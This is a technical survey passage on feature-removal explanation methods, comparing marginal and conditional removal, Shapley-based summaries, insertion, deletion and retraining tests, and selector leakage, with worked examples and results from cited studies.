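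### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right way to remove features depends on the question. Marginal removal suits questions about a particular model, while conditional removal is better for questions about the world that the data describe.

They support the first half with a model that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then followed each ranking to replace up to ten features with their averages. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear in the log-odds, and for such a model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change that comes from setting that feature to its average.

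Their case for the second half is more informative because the test's design doesn't favor either rule. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they gave some credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped.

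Yet switching to an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes, and using marginal scores worked about as well as using conditional scores. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional scores took six hours. So even someone who wants to learn about the world may not need conditional removal if they can choose the model.

Later work mostly accepts that the right way to remove features depends on the purpose. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* takes this view, using marginal removal by default but also checking the conditional results. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, examine what it means for a feature to be irrelevant and when different definitions agree. For example, "the model's formula doesn't use this feature" and "this feature adds no information to the others" pick out the same features if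 the outcome depends only on the features, no feature is determined by the rest, and some technical conditions hold.

The fire alarm does not meet the second condition. The hall detector is relevant in one sense because the alarm's formula uses it, but irrelevant in the other because anyone who can see the light and the kitchen detector learns nothing more from it. A better estimate would not remove this difference.

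### Credit for unused features as a test for proxies

The best-known defense of conditional removal is that it can give credit to features the model does not use, which is also the main objection to it. For example, a lender may leave race out of a model that still relies on a proxy for it. Marginal removal always gives race a score of zero, while conditional removal can reveal the link. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect with health survey data. Their model of five-year mortality did not use body mass index, but conditional removal gave the index credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference.

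An invented lender shows how well this works. The model approves applicants with probability 0.8 in neighborhood A and 0.4 in neighborhood B, and uses nothing else. Two racial groups are equally large. Three quarters of the first group live in A, and three quarters of the second live in B. For an applicant from the second group who lives in B, the predictions under conditional removal are:

| Features kept | Prediction |
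|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Race | 0.5 |
| Neighborhood | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.4 |

Race gets a Shapley value of −0.05 and neighborhood −0.15. The negative value for race correctly reflects that the second group does worse on average.

The size of race's score is harder to use. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that redundant features dilute conditional scores, and that the score of an unused feature can change sign from one dataset to another. Here, race's score would shrink to −0.02 if the dataset recorded the neighborhood in four equivalent ways, though the lender would treat everyone as before. In a city where the second group mostly lived in A, the same applicant's score for race would be +0.05 under the same model.

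Comparing the groups' average approval probabilities directly avoids both problems. The average is 0.7 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, however many times the dataset records the neighborhood. Chen and colleagues concede that correlation analysis can also find proxies. Raskutti and colleagues define proxy detection without referring to the lender's predictions, as testing whether a feature carries information about the protected attribute that the other features don't. Conditional scores are a reasonable first warning, but an auditor who already has data on race can answer these questions more directly.

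### What remains in dispute once the purpose is fixed

People who agree that an explanation should be "true to the model" can still disagree about whether a model's behavior includes what it does with impossible inputs. A second fire alarm, wired to the light instead of the hall detector, would sound in exactly the same real situations as the original. Conditional removal gives every feature 1/12 in both alarms. Marginal removal gives (1/8, 1/8, 0) for the original and (0, 1/8, 1/8) for the second, but it distinguishes them only by using impossible inputs in which the light and the hall detector don't match.

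An engineer about to unplug the light needs the marginal answer, but someone who only wants to predict when the alarm will sound in normal use doesn't. The malware paper counts these artificial cases as a failure of marginal removal and proves that they arise whenever the kept and removed groups of features depend on each other. That criticism seems less convincing for malware than for most subjects, since an attacker can edit a file to create feature combinations absent from the training data.

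Being "true to the data" is no more precise, because one must still choose which links between features to preserve. *RelShap* (2026) considers a feature that is computed from another, as a tax band is computed from income. Its method fills in the matching tax band when it keeps income, but draws income from the whole population when it keeps only the tax band. For a linear model, this moves half of the tax band's marginal score to income. Income therefore gets half the credit if the model uses only the tax band, but the tax band gets none if the model uses only income. In the fire alarm example, the method gives the light no credit if the light is treated as the computed feature. This answers the critics' main objection in this case without ignoring every link, but someone has to specify which feature determines the other.

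A loan applicant who asks what to change may need a different explanation, one that accounts for how changing one feature affects others. Paying off a debt, for example, could also raise the applicant's credit score, but editing one number in the application would not. *FADO* argues that marginal and conditional scores can both be faithful to their own targets and still miss this effect, because neither identifies the process that generated the data. The loan experiment changed one number at a time, so it shows how to alter the model's output for a given record, not which real change would help the applicant most.

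*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* finds that neither shapr nor xplainfi, two software packages that estimate conditional scores, provides confidence intervals with established guarantees. This matters more for conditional removal than for marginal removal, because under conditional removal a feature the model doesn't use can have a true score above zero. An auditor who finds a small global score for race can't tell from these packages whether it reflects a real link or noise in the estimate.

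## Whether tests can rank the combinations

A practitioner could try several combinations of the three choices and keep whichever scores best on a test, rather than argue about which removal rule is correct. Covert and colleagues tried this in 2021 with 80 explanation methods, 68 of them new. They found that the best-scoring method can depend on how the test itself removes features.

### Eighty combinations on three datasets

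The experiments combined five removal rules with five summaries, giving 25 methods per dataset. The removal rules were fixed default values, uniform removal, the product of marginals, the joint marginal, and a surrogate model that approximates conditional removal. The summaries were removing one feature, adding one, the mean when included, Banzhaf values and Shapley values. The census data has only 12 features, so a separate model could also be trained for every subset of features, which added five more methods for that dataset.

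| | Census income | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Breast cancer subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LightGBM (boosted trees), 12 features | 14-layer neural network, 784 pixels | Logistic regression, 100 genes |
| Behavior explained | Prediction for one person | Loss on one image | Loss over the dataset |
| Methods | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Comparison | Distances between explanations for 256 people | Insertion and deletion scores for 100 digits | Accuracy of new models trained on the top 1 to 20 genes, measured by their loss |

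On the census data, explanations that used default values or uniform removal differed greatly from the others. The product of marginals and the joint marginal gave nearly identical explanations, so either the features are only weakly related or the model makes little use of their relationships. Among the summaries, the mean-when-included summary differed most from the rest, probably because all its scores share a constant.

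Covert and colleagues then used the separate models as the ground truth, because these were their most reliable approximation of conditional removal. The surrogate's explanations were closest to those of the separate models on average, despite occasional large errors. The comparison measures only how well each rule approximates conditional removal, so it can't support choosing conditional removal.

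The explanations differed more on the digits. In an image of a four, the blank gap at the top matters because closing it would turn the four into a nine. Explanations that replaced pixels with zeros assigned the gap no importance, since its pixels were already zero. Uniform removal and the product of marginals often produced noisy pictures.

With the surrogate, removing one pixel at a time also produced mostly noise, but adding one pixel at a time gave a picture close to the one from Shapley values. The noise therefore came from combining the surrogate with single-pixel removal. This matters in practice because far more published methods remove one feature than add one.

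For the cancer data, Covert and colleagues used records from 510 patients and a random set of 100 genes. They ranked the genes with each method, trained new models on the top gene, the top two and so on up to 20, and averaged the losses. The surrogate with Shapley values did best overall. The mean when included did about as well, which makes sense because the constant shared by all its scores doesn't affect the order of the genes. Adding one gene at a time did poorly, possibly because it ignores interactions. Uniform removal also did poorly, whichever summary it was combined with.

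This last ranking is easy to accept when the goal is to choose a few genes for a new model, because that is the task tested. But the test used few patients and only one random set of genes, so small differences between methods could easily change in another sample.

### How insertion and deletion tests work

Most users want to know whether an explanation is faithful to a model they already have. The usual tests for this are insertion and deletion:

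1. Compute an explanation and rank the features from most to least important.
2. For deletion, remove the top feature and run the model again. Remove the second as well, and continue until nothing is left.
3. For insertion, start with nothing and restore the features in the same order. This passes through the same inputs as removing the least important features first.
4. Plot the model's output or loss at each step and measure the area under the curve.

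If $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_d$ is the ranking and $T_k = \{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k\}$ contains its top $k$ features, the two scores for a loss are, up to small differences in how studies count the endpoints,

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \ell\bigl(F_{\text{test}}(x_{D \setminus T_k}), y\bigr), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \ell\bigl(F_{\text{test}}(x_{T_k}), y\bigr).$$

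A good ranking makes the loss rise quickly during deletion and fall quickly during insertion, so the deletion score should be high and the insertion score low. In studies that track the predicted probability of the correct class instead, the deletion score should be low and the insertion score high.

The formula contains a subset function, $F_{\text{test}}$, so whoever runs the test has to choose a removal rule. This choice affects the scores in the fire alarm example, where both detectors have gone off and the light is on. We track the prediction as we delete features. If the test sets removed features to zero, the prediction drops from 1 to 0 once both detectors are gone. This takes two removals if the ranking puts the light last and three otherwise, so the other rankings score worse. If the test uses conditional removal, the prediction stays at 1 until the last feature is removed and then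 falls to 3/4, whatever the order. All six rankings get the same score, including those that put the light first.

### The same explanations in a different order

Covert and colleagues scored their digit explanations with three versions of the test. The first replaced removed pixels with zeros, the second used the surrogate, and the third used a new model trained on images with missing pixels. These are the deletion scores for explanations based on Shapley values (higher is better).

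| Removal rule in the explanation | Test with zeros | Test with surrogate | Test with new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default values (zeros) | 10.286 | 0.466 | 0.690 |
| Uniform | 5.003 | 0.720 | 0.833 |
| Product of marginals | 5.611 | 0.888 | 1.060 |
| Joint marginal | 6.797 | 1.451 | 1.781 |
| Surrogate | 4.443 | 3.151 | 3.728 |

Zeros ranked first when the test used zeros and last when it used the surrogate. The surrogate moved from last to first, and the other three rules kept their order. The explanations and the model they explained were the same in every column. The insertion scores for the two rules also reversed (lower is better). Zeros scored 0.134 and the surrogate 0.347 when the test used zeros, but zeros scored 0.100 and the surrogate 0.014 when the test used the surrogate.

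The reversal happens because the test uses the same removal rule as the method. A Shapley value averages the change in $u$ from adding a feature over every order in which features could be added. A deletion test removes features in the reverse of one of those orders and sums the values of $u$ along the way. If the explanation and the test share a removal rule, they use the same $u$, so the explanation already summarizes the values that determine its score.

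The test can also match a method's other two choices, which are the output it tracks and how it summarizes effects. Covert and colleagues measured loss because their explanations were about loss. They think Shapley values did well because the test passes through subsets of every size, and the Shapley value gives every size the same total weight.

A linear model shows how the removal rule used in a test can change which ranking scores best. Let $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, with the input (5, 8) and feature averages of 4 and 2. Replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output by 10, and replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers it by 8, so a deletion test with zeros gives the best score to a ranking with $x_1$ first. Replacing the features with their averages lowers the output by 2 and 6, so a test with averages gives the best score to a ranking with $x_2$ first. In each case, the explanation that uses the same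 baseline as the test produces the best-scoring ranking.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for any linear model, when the test sets removed features to zero, the best ranking orders features by weight times value, as occlusion, RISE and gradient × input all do. They also claim that if the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, the best ranking orders features by weight alone, largest first. This appears to be backwards, and the smallest weights should come first. The noise raises each removed feature by 0.5 on average, so removing the features with the largest weights first makes the output rise fastest, which is the worst result for deletion. Their broader point, that the best order depends on the test even for a linear model, still holds.

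### Why retraining is not neutral

The third version of the test ranked the five removal rules exactly as the surrogate test did, with 3.728 for the surrogate and 0.690 for zeros, even though none of the explanations had the apparent advantage of using the new model. Covert and colleagues explain that the new model and the surrogate both approximate conditional removal. A fire alarm retrained in this way would learn to rely on the light when the detectors are missing, so the light would score as useful even though it has no effect on the original alarm. They conclude that this version of the test measures how much information the chosen features carry rather than faithfulness to the original model.

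*Remove and retrain* (ROAR), an older retraining test, has a similar problem. It removes the pixels that an explanation scores highest from every image in a dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) explains that accuracy should drop quickly as more pixels are removed if the explanation found the influential ones. Because the new model is trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity is less likely to cause the drop. But the original ROAR study found that many popular explanation methods did no better than ranking pixels at random.

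Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute part of this to negative scores. Some pixels in a picture of a kite may be evidence for "kite" but stronger evidence for another class, and so score below zero. A test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first leaves these in place, and the retrained model can use them to recognize kites. When Cai and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 90% of features on three image datasets, three gradient methods all did worse than random. When they instead kept the top 10% and retrained, Integrated Gradients beat the other two every time.

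They take this as a sign that the new test is better, because theory predicts that Integrated Gradients should do best. But that prediction is based partly on the method's explicit baseline, which the test also uses to fill in removed pixels. Cai and colleagues defend using the same baseline for both, arguing that a score has meaning only relative to its baseline, so removing features in some other way can bias the result. This is a reasonable way to test a method with a given baseline, but it can't show which baseline a user should choose.

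A matching baseline doesn't guarantee a good score either. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cai and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between keeping the top features and removing them. They retrained only the model's final layer for both versions of the test. Integrated Gradients had a gap of 21.5 on one network but only 3.3 on another, where its rankings were almost indistinguishable from random ones.

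### The case for a fair test

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) make the most developed argument that a fair test exists. They ranked six gradient and backpropagation methods and a random baseline on 100 photographs, using 40 versions of the test that combined five ways of filling in missing regions, four region sizes and two networks. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first produced 23, so anyone promoting a method could pick the version in which it did best.

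Their solution is to subtract one area from the other:

$$\text{symmetric relevance gain} = A_{\text{least important first}} - A_{\text{most important first}}.$$

If a removal rule barely disturbs the model, removing regions in random order might give an area of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good explanation can then push the most-important-first area far below 0.9, but it can raise the least-important-first area by at most 0.1. Under a harsher rule with a random area of 0.2, the least-important-first area can rise by up to 0.8, while the most-important-first area can fall by at most 0.2. The symmetric score uses both directions, so a random explanation always scores 0 on average and the theoretical maximum is always 1.

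With this score, the 40 versions gave only 7 different rankings, which differed in the order of neighboring, low-ranked methods. This shows that the symmetric score can rank gradient methods more consistently. None of the methods compared removes features, so the result doesn't show whether the score can rank removal rules.

Blücher and colleagues also tested Shapley values with different removal rules. Shapley values scored 0.47 when both the explanation and the test filled in missing regions from the surrounding pixels. In the same test, Shapley values that used the average color scored 0.40, ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation at 0.35 and PredDiff at 0.33. The researchers find this reassuring because Shapley values beat the alternatives even when their removal rule differed from the test's.

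In their appendix, when the test used the average color, Shapley values with that rule ranked first and those based on surrounding pixels ranked last, 0.04 behind. When the test used surrounding pixels, the two traded places, with a gap of 0.07. So the symmetric score can separate Shapley values from weaker methods in this setting, but the choice of removal rule still depends on the test.

Mismatches can also hurt scores much more than they did here. In Covert and colleagues' deletion test with zeros, Shapley values from the surrogate scored 4.443, below the 4.797 for replacing one pixel at a time with zero. That test used 784 separate pixels and one order of removal, whereas Blücher and colleagues divided each photograph into 25 regions and combined both orders. Either difference might explain why the mismatch hurt their Shapley values less.

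### How masking changes rankings in photographs

Picard and colleagues tried the symmetric score with 12 methods and 10 ways of masking pixels and found it as unstable as the tests it combines. They think Blücher and colleagues got consistent rankings because their masks removed relatively little information.

In their own deletion tests of more than 15 methods, the ranking changed substantially with the mask. Rankings from insertion tests were much steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution, meaning unlike those the network had learned from. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of mask, so a method does well if the first few pixels it selects make the image look normal again. A stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles strange images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*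 (2022) had already pointed out that both lost information and strange inputs can lower the prediction.

More realistic masks can also cause a test to penalize a correct explanation. Suppose a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow and a generator fills the gap using the rest of the picture, the generator will probably paint more snow. The prediction then hardly changes, so an explanation that correctly identified the snow scores poorly. In Picard and colleagues' experiments, existing masks that removed more information also made images stranger. They propose a mask designed for each network, an image that produces almost no activity in the layer before the output. This mask offers a better compromise between removing information and keeping images normal, but a test that uses it still measures the effect of only one kind of removal.

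Researchers still report these scores for new methods. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) reports that its masks beat occlusion on the areas under both the insertion and deletion curves. However, occlusion did better for roughly the first 20% of pixels in both tests, and again after about 60% in the insertion test. Someone who wants to see only the few most important regions might still prefer occlusion.

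### Tests for text and time series

Some tests for language models keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method can do better merely by giving higher scores. Suppose two methods rank three words in the same order, one with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with scores half as large. On average, the test keeps 1.8 words for the first method and 0.9 for the second, so the first may preserve the model's answer better just because more of the text remains.

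In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) corrected for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They compared methods on two language models, Llama and Mistral. Their own gradient-based method did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. Equalizing the expected share of words makes the comparison fairer, but the test still replaces the removed words' internal representations with zeros.

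The clearest recent reversal comes from experiments on GRAIL, which regenerates parts of a heartbeat. Menadjiev and colleagues scored each method under two removal rules, one that regenerated the missing part realistically and one that used a cruder replacement. The score is the rank correlation between the importance a method gives each part and the change in the model's output when that part is missing.

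| Method | Synthetic signals, realistic | Synthetic signals, crude | Heartbeats, realistic | Heartbeats, crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |

On the synthetic signals, GRAIL had the best score under its own kind of removal and a negative score under the other, cruder kind. Menadjiev and colleagues call this problem "teaching-to-the-test" and report both scores for every method. In the full results on real heartbeats, all the scores were positive, but eight of the twelve rival methods still beat GRAIL under the cruder removal. Menadjiev and colleagues say that the disagreement disappears on this data, but they base this on a comparison with only the two methods most similar to GRAIL.

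A direct check of the generator also showed that its uncertainty estimates were poor on the same data where GRAIL scored highest. A high score under realistic removal therefore does not prove that the generator's signals are realistic.

### Stated purposes and known answers

Because of these biases, Covert and colleagues advise users to choose the test most relevant to their purpose. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". On this view, the two tests on the digits measured different things, so the reversal is not a contradiction.

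However, a developer can state a purpose after seeing which test their method does best on. Choosing the removal rule first, for reasons unrelated to the methods, would prevent that. The application sometimes supplies such a reason. If a hospital's software enters zero whenever a sensor fails, a deletion test with zeros gives the model the kind of input it will receive in use. If the hospital plans to train a replacement model and wants to know which measurements it could stop collecting, a retraining test is more relevant.

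Others want to check explanations against a known answer. This requires precise knowledge of how the model behaves, but people want explanations because they lack that knowledge, which Cai and colleagues describe as a paradox. Blücher and colleagues mention synthetic datasets as one alternative to removal tests, since researchers can plant a signal in a known place and check whether the explanation highlights it. But a trained model may have learned to use something else, so the location of the signal is not always the right answer for that model.

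Writing the model by hand avoids that problem, but it doesn't settle which removal rule to use. Even though we know the fire alarm's full formula, the light's Shapley value is 0 under marginal removal and 1/12 under conditional removal. We can calculate both values exactly from the formula, so it is a good test of software designed to estimate either one. A program that reports 1/12 for the light is correct only if it is meant to estimate conditional Shapley values rather than marginal ones.

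## Whether the choices can be mixed freely, and which combinations remain untried

Covert and colleagues call the three choices independent because every combination produces an explanation. This doesn't settle whether one choice can undermine another or make up for its flaws.

### How removal and summary affect stability

Good evidence for independence comes from Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. They asked how much a method's scores can change when the input changes slightly. For methods that explain a prediction using baseline, marginal or conditional removal, they proved that

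$$\frac{\|a(x) - a(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2} \;\le\; g \times h,$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$ and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is ordinary distance. The factor $g$ depends on the model and the removal rule, and $h$ depends only on the summary and the number of features. Someone who invents a new combination can therefore multiply two known factors instead of studying the pair from scratch.

For baseline and marginal removal, $g$ equals $L$, the most the prediction can change per unit of change in the input. For conditional removal, $g$ is $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest size a prediction can have (1 for a probability) and $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the kept ones. If the features are independent, $M$ is zero and $g$ is again $L$. For two standardized, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, Lin and colleagues' formula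 gives an $M$ of about 1.54. For a classifier with $L = 1$, this raises $g$ from 1 to 4.1. At a correlation of 0.99, $g$ is about 11.

An invented example shows where the extra instability comes from. A hospital model predicts a risk of 0.6 for patients seen by the night team and 0.2 for those seen by the day team, and ignores arrival time. Each team sees half of all patients, but the night team sees 90% of those who arrive just before 8 a.m. and 10% of those who arrive just after. We explain the model's predictions for two night-team patients who arrived two minutes apart.

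| Patient | Removal | Shapley value of arrival time | Shapley value of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived 7:59 | Conditional | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Arrived 8:01 | Conditional | −0.08 | +0.28 |
| Either | Marginal | 0 | +0.20 |

The records are almost identical and the predictions are the same, yet under conditional removal the score for arrival time changes sign.

Conditional removal does better when the model changes instead of the input. Under baseline or marginal removal, the limit on how far the scores can move depends on the largest gap between the old and new models on any input, but under conditional removal only gaps on realistic inputs count. This matters because a developer can hide a model's use of a sensitive feature from LIME or SHAP by changing how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Lin and colleagues cite work that demonstrated this attack, and other work in which conditional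 removal exposed the hidden feature. An auditor who suspects manipulation therefore has a reason to prefer conditional removal, but someone comparing two similar patients has a reason to avoid it.

The summary factor $h$ is the same for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and removing one feature at a time. A separate bound based on the spectral norm distinguishes them. The spectral norm is the most that a summary can magnify an error in the full list of $2^d$ values of $u$, with errors measured by the square root of their summed squares.

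| Summary | $h$ | $h$ for ten features | Spectral norm | Norm for ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | $2\sqrt{d}$ | 6.3 | $1/2^{d/2-1}$ | 0.06 |
| Mean when included | $\sqrt{d}$ | 3.2 | $\sqrt{(d+1)/2^d}$ | 0.10 |
| Shapley value | $2\sqrt{d}$ | 6.3 | $\sqrt{2/d}$ | 0.45 |
| Remove one | $2\sqrt{d}$ | 6.3 | $\sqrt{d+1}$ | 3.3 |

To see what the norms mean, suppose that noise raises the prediction by 0.05 when one particular feature is missing, and affects no other subset. With ten features, that feature's remove-one score falls by the full 0.05. Its Shapley value falls by only 0.005 and its Banzhaf value by 0.0001, because both average over many subsets. This matters for removal rules that estimate each value of $u$ from a few random samples.

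A small norm alone doesn't justify choosing a summary, since a method that always returned zero would be perfectly stable. Lin and colleagues therefore compare only summaries whose scores stay between a feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. The Banzhaf value has the lowest norm among those that also give interchangeable features equal scores, while the Shapley value has the lowest among those whose scores add up to the total change in the prediction.

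These theorems only partly support independence. They give worst-case limits, which the researchers describe as often far too cautious, and the actual sensitivity can depend on which removal rule is paired with which summary method. In the fire alarm example, the removal rule made no difference to the remove-one scores but changed the Shapley values. The theorems also assume the method can calculate every value of $u$ exactly, and they don't cover behaviors based on loss.

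One experiment suggests that a user can improve stability without changing the attribution method. On a wine-quality dataset, Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$. The Shapley values became more stable under all three removal rules.

### When the selector trains the removal rule

The framework builds an explanation in one direction, from $F$ to $u$ to the summary. L2X and INVASE break this order by training the selector, which chooses the features, together with the predictor that uses them. The predictor is the subset function $F$, so the summary determines which subsets $F$ learns from. Instead of the average output given the kept values, $F$ learns the average given those values and the fact that the selector chose them:

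$$F(x_S) \approx \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S\bigr].$$

In the fire alarm example, the selector could show the light whenever the alarm is sounding and show nothing otherwise. The predictor would then learn that a visible light means the alarm is sounding, even if the light is off. When only the kitchen detector has gone off, $F$ would be 1 with just the light visible, whereas conditional removal gives 1/2.

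Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training rewards using the choice of feature as a code for the label. If the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features selects at most one feature.

They demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits with EVAL-X, a separate predictor that can't learn any selector's code because it is trained on randomly chosen subsets of pixels. BASE-X, a control, uses REAL-X's optimization procedure but trains the selector and predictor together.

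| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X reached 96% accuracy by showing its predictor a single pixel per image. With the same pixels, EVAL-X did little better than guessing among ten digits. The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X suggests that separate training accounts for the difference, though the test favors REAL-X somewhat because EVAL-X and REAL-X's predictor learn in the same way. In a check without this bias, two radiologists ranked the methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three methods ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

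Joint training also hides features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues' example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to a patient's risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. The selector's choice of scan reveals the troponin result, so it can leave troponin out and use one fewer feature. On three synthetic datasets with such a feature, REAL-X selected it every time, L2X in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

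### Whether separate training is enough

Later papers disagree about whether REAL-X leaks. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, list it as free of leakage. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, found that it leaks. They built a problem with ten binary features and calculated the lowest error that any leak-free method could achieve for each number of selected features. REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and TabNet all had errors below that limit.

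The two papers define leakage differently. REAL-X meets the first paper's standard because its predictor cannot learn a code from the selector. But the selector still takes every feature as input, so its choice can depend on values it leaves out. Oosterhuis and colleagues count that as leakage, and prove that a selection is leak-free only if its probability depends solely on the selected values.

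*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong even with a perfect $F$. The inputs are three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and copies $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. The explanation can show only one feature. Showing whichever coin the label copies gives an average log-likelihood of −0.64 bits, while always showing $c$ gives −1 bit. The better-scoring explanation never shows $c$, although $c$ determines which coin the label copies.

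The same thing happens if a method penalizes each feature it includes, as REAL-X does. Adding $c$ to the chosen coin improves the score by only 0.17 bits, so any larger penalty leaves $c$ out. The high-value subset summary causes this, and a better removal rule wouldn't help. Puli and colleagues prove that the best explanation under EVAL-X never encodes anything if it can include as many features as it needs. A limit on size removes this guarantee. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a practical example from film reviews, where ten-token explanations built to encode the predicted label scored 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X.

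Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, selects features one at a time and bases each decision only on the values it has already revealed. It meets their standard, but it has to choose the first feature before seeing any values. For the fire alarm, SUWR might always start with the kitchen detector, stop if it has gone off, and otherwise look at the hall detector. When only the hall detector has gone off, the explanation includes both detectors, whereas a high-value search would name just the hall detector. The standard seems right for a system that must make its prediction from the selected features alone. It is harsh for explaining an existing model's prediction, because the explainer is supposed to look at the whole input and the reader wants the features that mattered for that prediction.

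Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training and change the removal rule instead. Their method replaces part of each feature with a random value:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat{x}_j,$$

where the selector sets $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw from feature $j$'s values in the data. A fixed zero is easy for the predictor to recognize as a sign that the selector hid something, but a random draw looks like an ordinary value. Only draws from the conditional distribution rule out leakage completely. With separate draws, a light that is on while the hall detector is quiet would still reveal that something had been replaced. The researchers argue that such clues are much harder to learn, and found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

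The choice of behavior can cause leakage too. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that only a method that knows the label can choose features that predict it better than the complete input does. Suppose flu has a probability of 0.7 given a fever, 0.3 given a rash and 0.5 given both, and a method must choose one symptom to show for each patient who has both. If the method tracks the loss against the true diagnosis, it shows the fever when the patient has flu and the rash when the patient doesn't. The symptom shown then always gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.7, although the two symptoms together give it only 0.5.

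The three choices are independent as mathematical objects once $F$ and $u$ are fixed. The claim of independence is less reliable for methods that learn $F$, because training can make the choices depend on each other without changing any of the three labels.

### Repairing removal with a different summary

One choice can offset problems caused by another. Under conditional removal, the fire alarm's light gets credit although the model doesn't use it, and each additional light reduces the kitchen detector's credit. Two variants of the Shapley value address these problems without changing the removal rule.

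Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The hall detector switches on the light, so we keep the three orders in which the hall detector comes before the light. Owen values average only over orders that keep the members of a group together, and here we group the hall detector with its light.

| Summary, under conditional removal | Hall detector | Kitchen detector | Light |
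|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Owen value | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The asymmetric version gives the light no credit, but it gives the hall detector twice as much as the kitchen detector, although the alarm responds to both in the same way. The Owen value still gives the light some credit, but the kitchen detector gets 1/8, as it would if the light didn't exist. With eight lights in the group, the kitchen detector would still get 1/8, while its ordinary Shapley value would be 1/40.

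Both variants need outside knowledge, either of what causes what or of which features belong together. Restricting the orders can also reduce stability. The most extreme asymmetric version permits only one order, and with ten features its spectral norm is 1.98, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary Shapley value. Lin and colleagues show that 1.98 is the largest norm possible, for ten features, when a summary's scores add up to the total change and stay within each feature's range of marginal contributions.

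### A map of the 26 methods

The table arranges Covert and colleagues' methods by removal rule and summary. Methods without a note in parentheses explain the prediction. The table has more than 26 entries because some methods have several versions.

| Removal rule | Shapley value | Remove one | Other scores | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | | Occlusion; CXPlain (loss) | RISE | |
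| Default values | | | LIME for images | Masking Model |
| Extended pixels | | | | MIR |
| Blurring | | | | Meaningful Perturbations; Extremal Perturbations |
| Generator | | | | FIDO-CA |
| LIME's rule for tables | | | LIME for tables | |
| Uniform | IME (2010) | | | |
| Product of marginals | QII | | | |
| Joint marginal | KernelSHAP | Permutation test (dataset loss) | | |
| Conditional | SHAP; LossSHAP (loss); SAGE (dataset loss); Shapley Effects (dataset loss against output) | PredDiff; conditional permutation test (dataset loss) | | |
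| Tree paths | TreeSHAP | | | |
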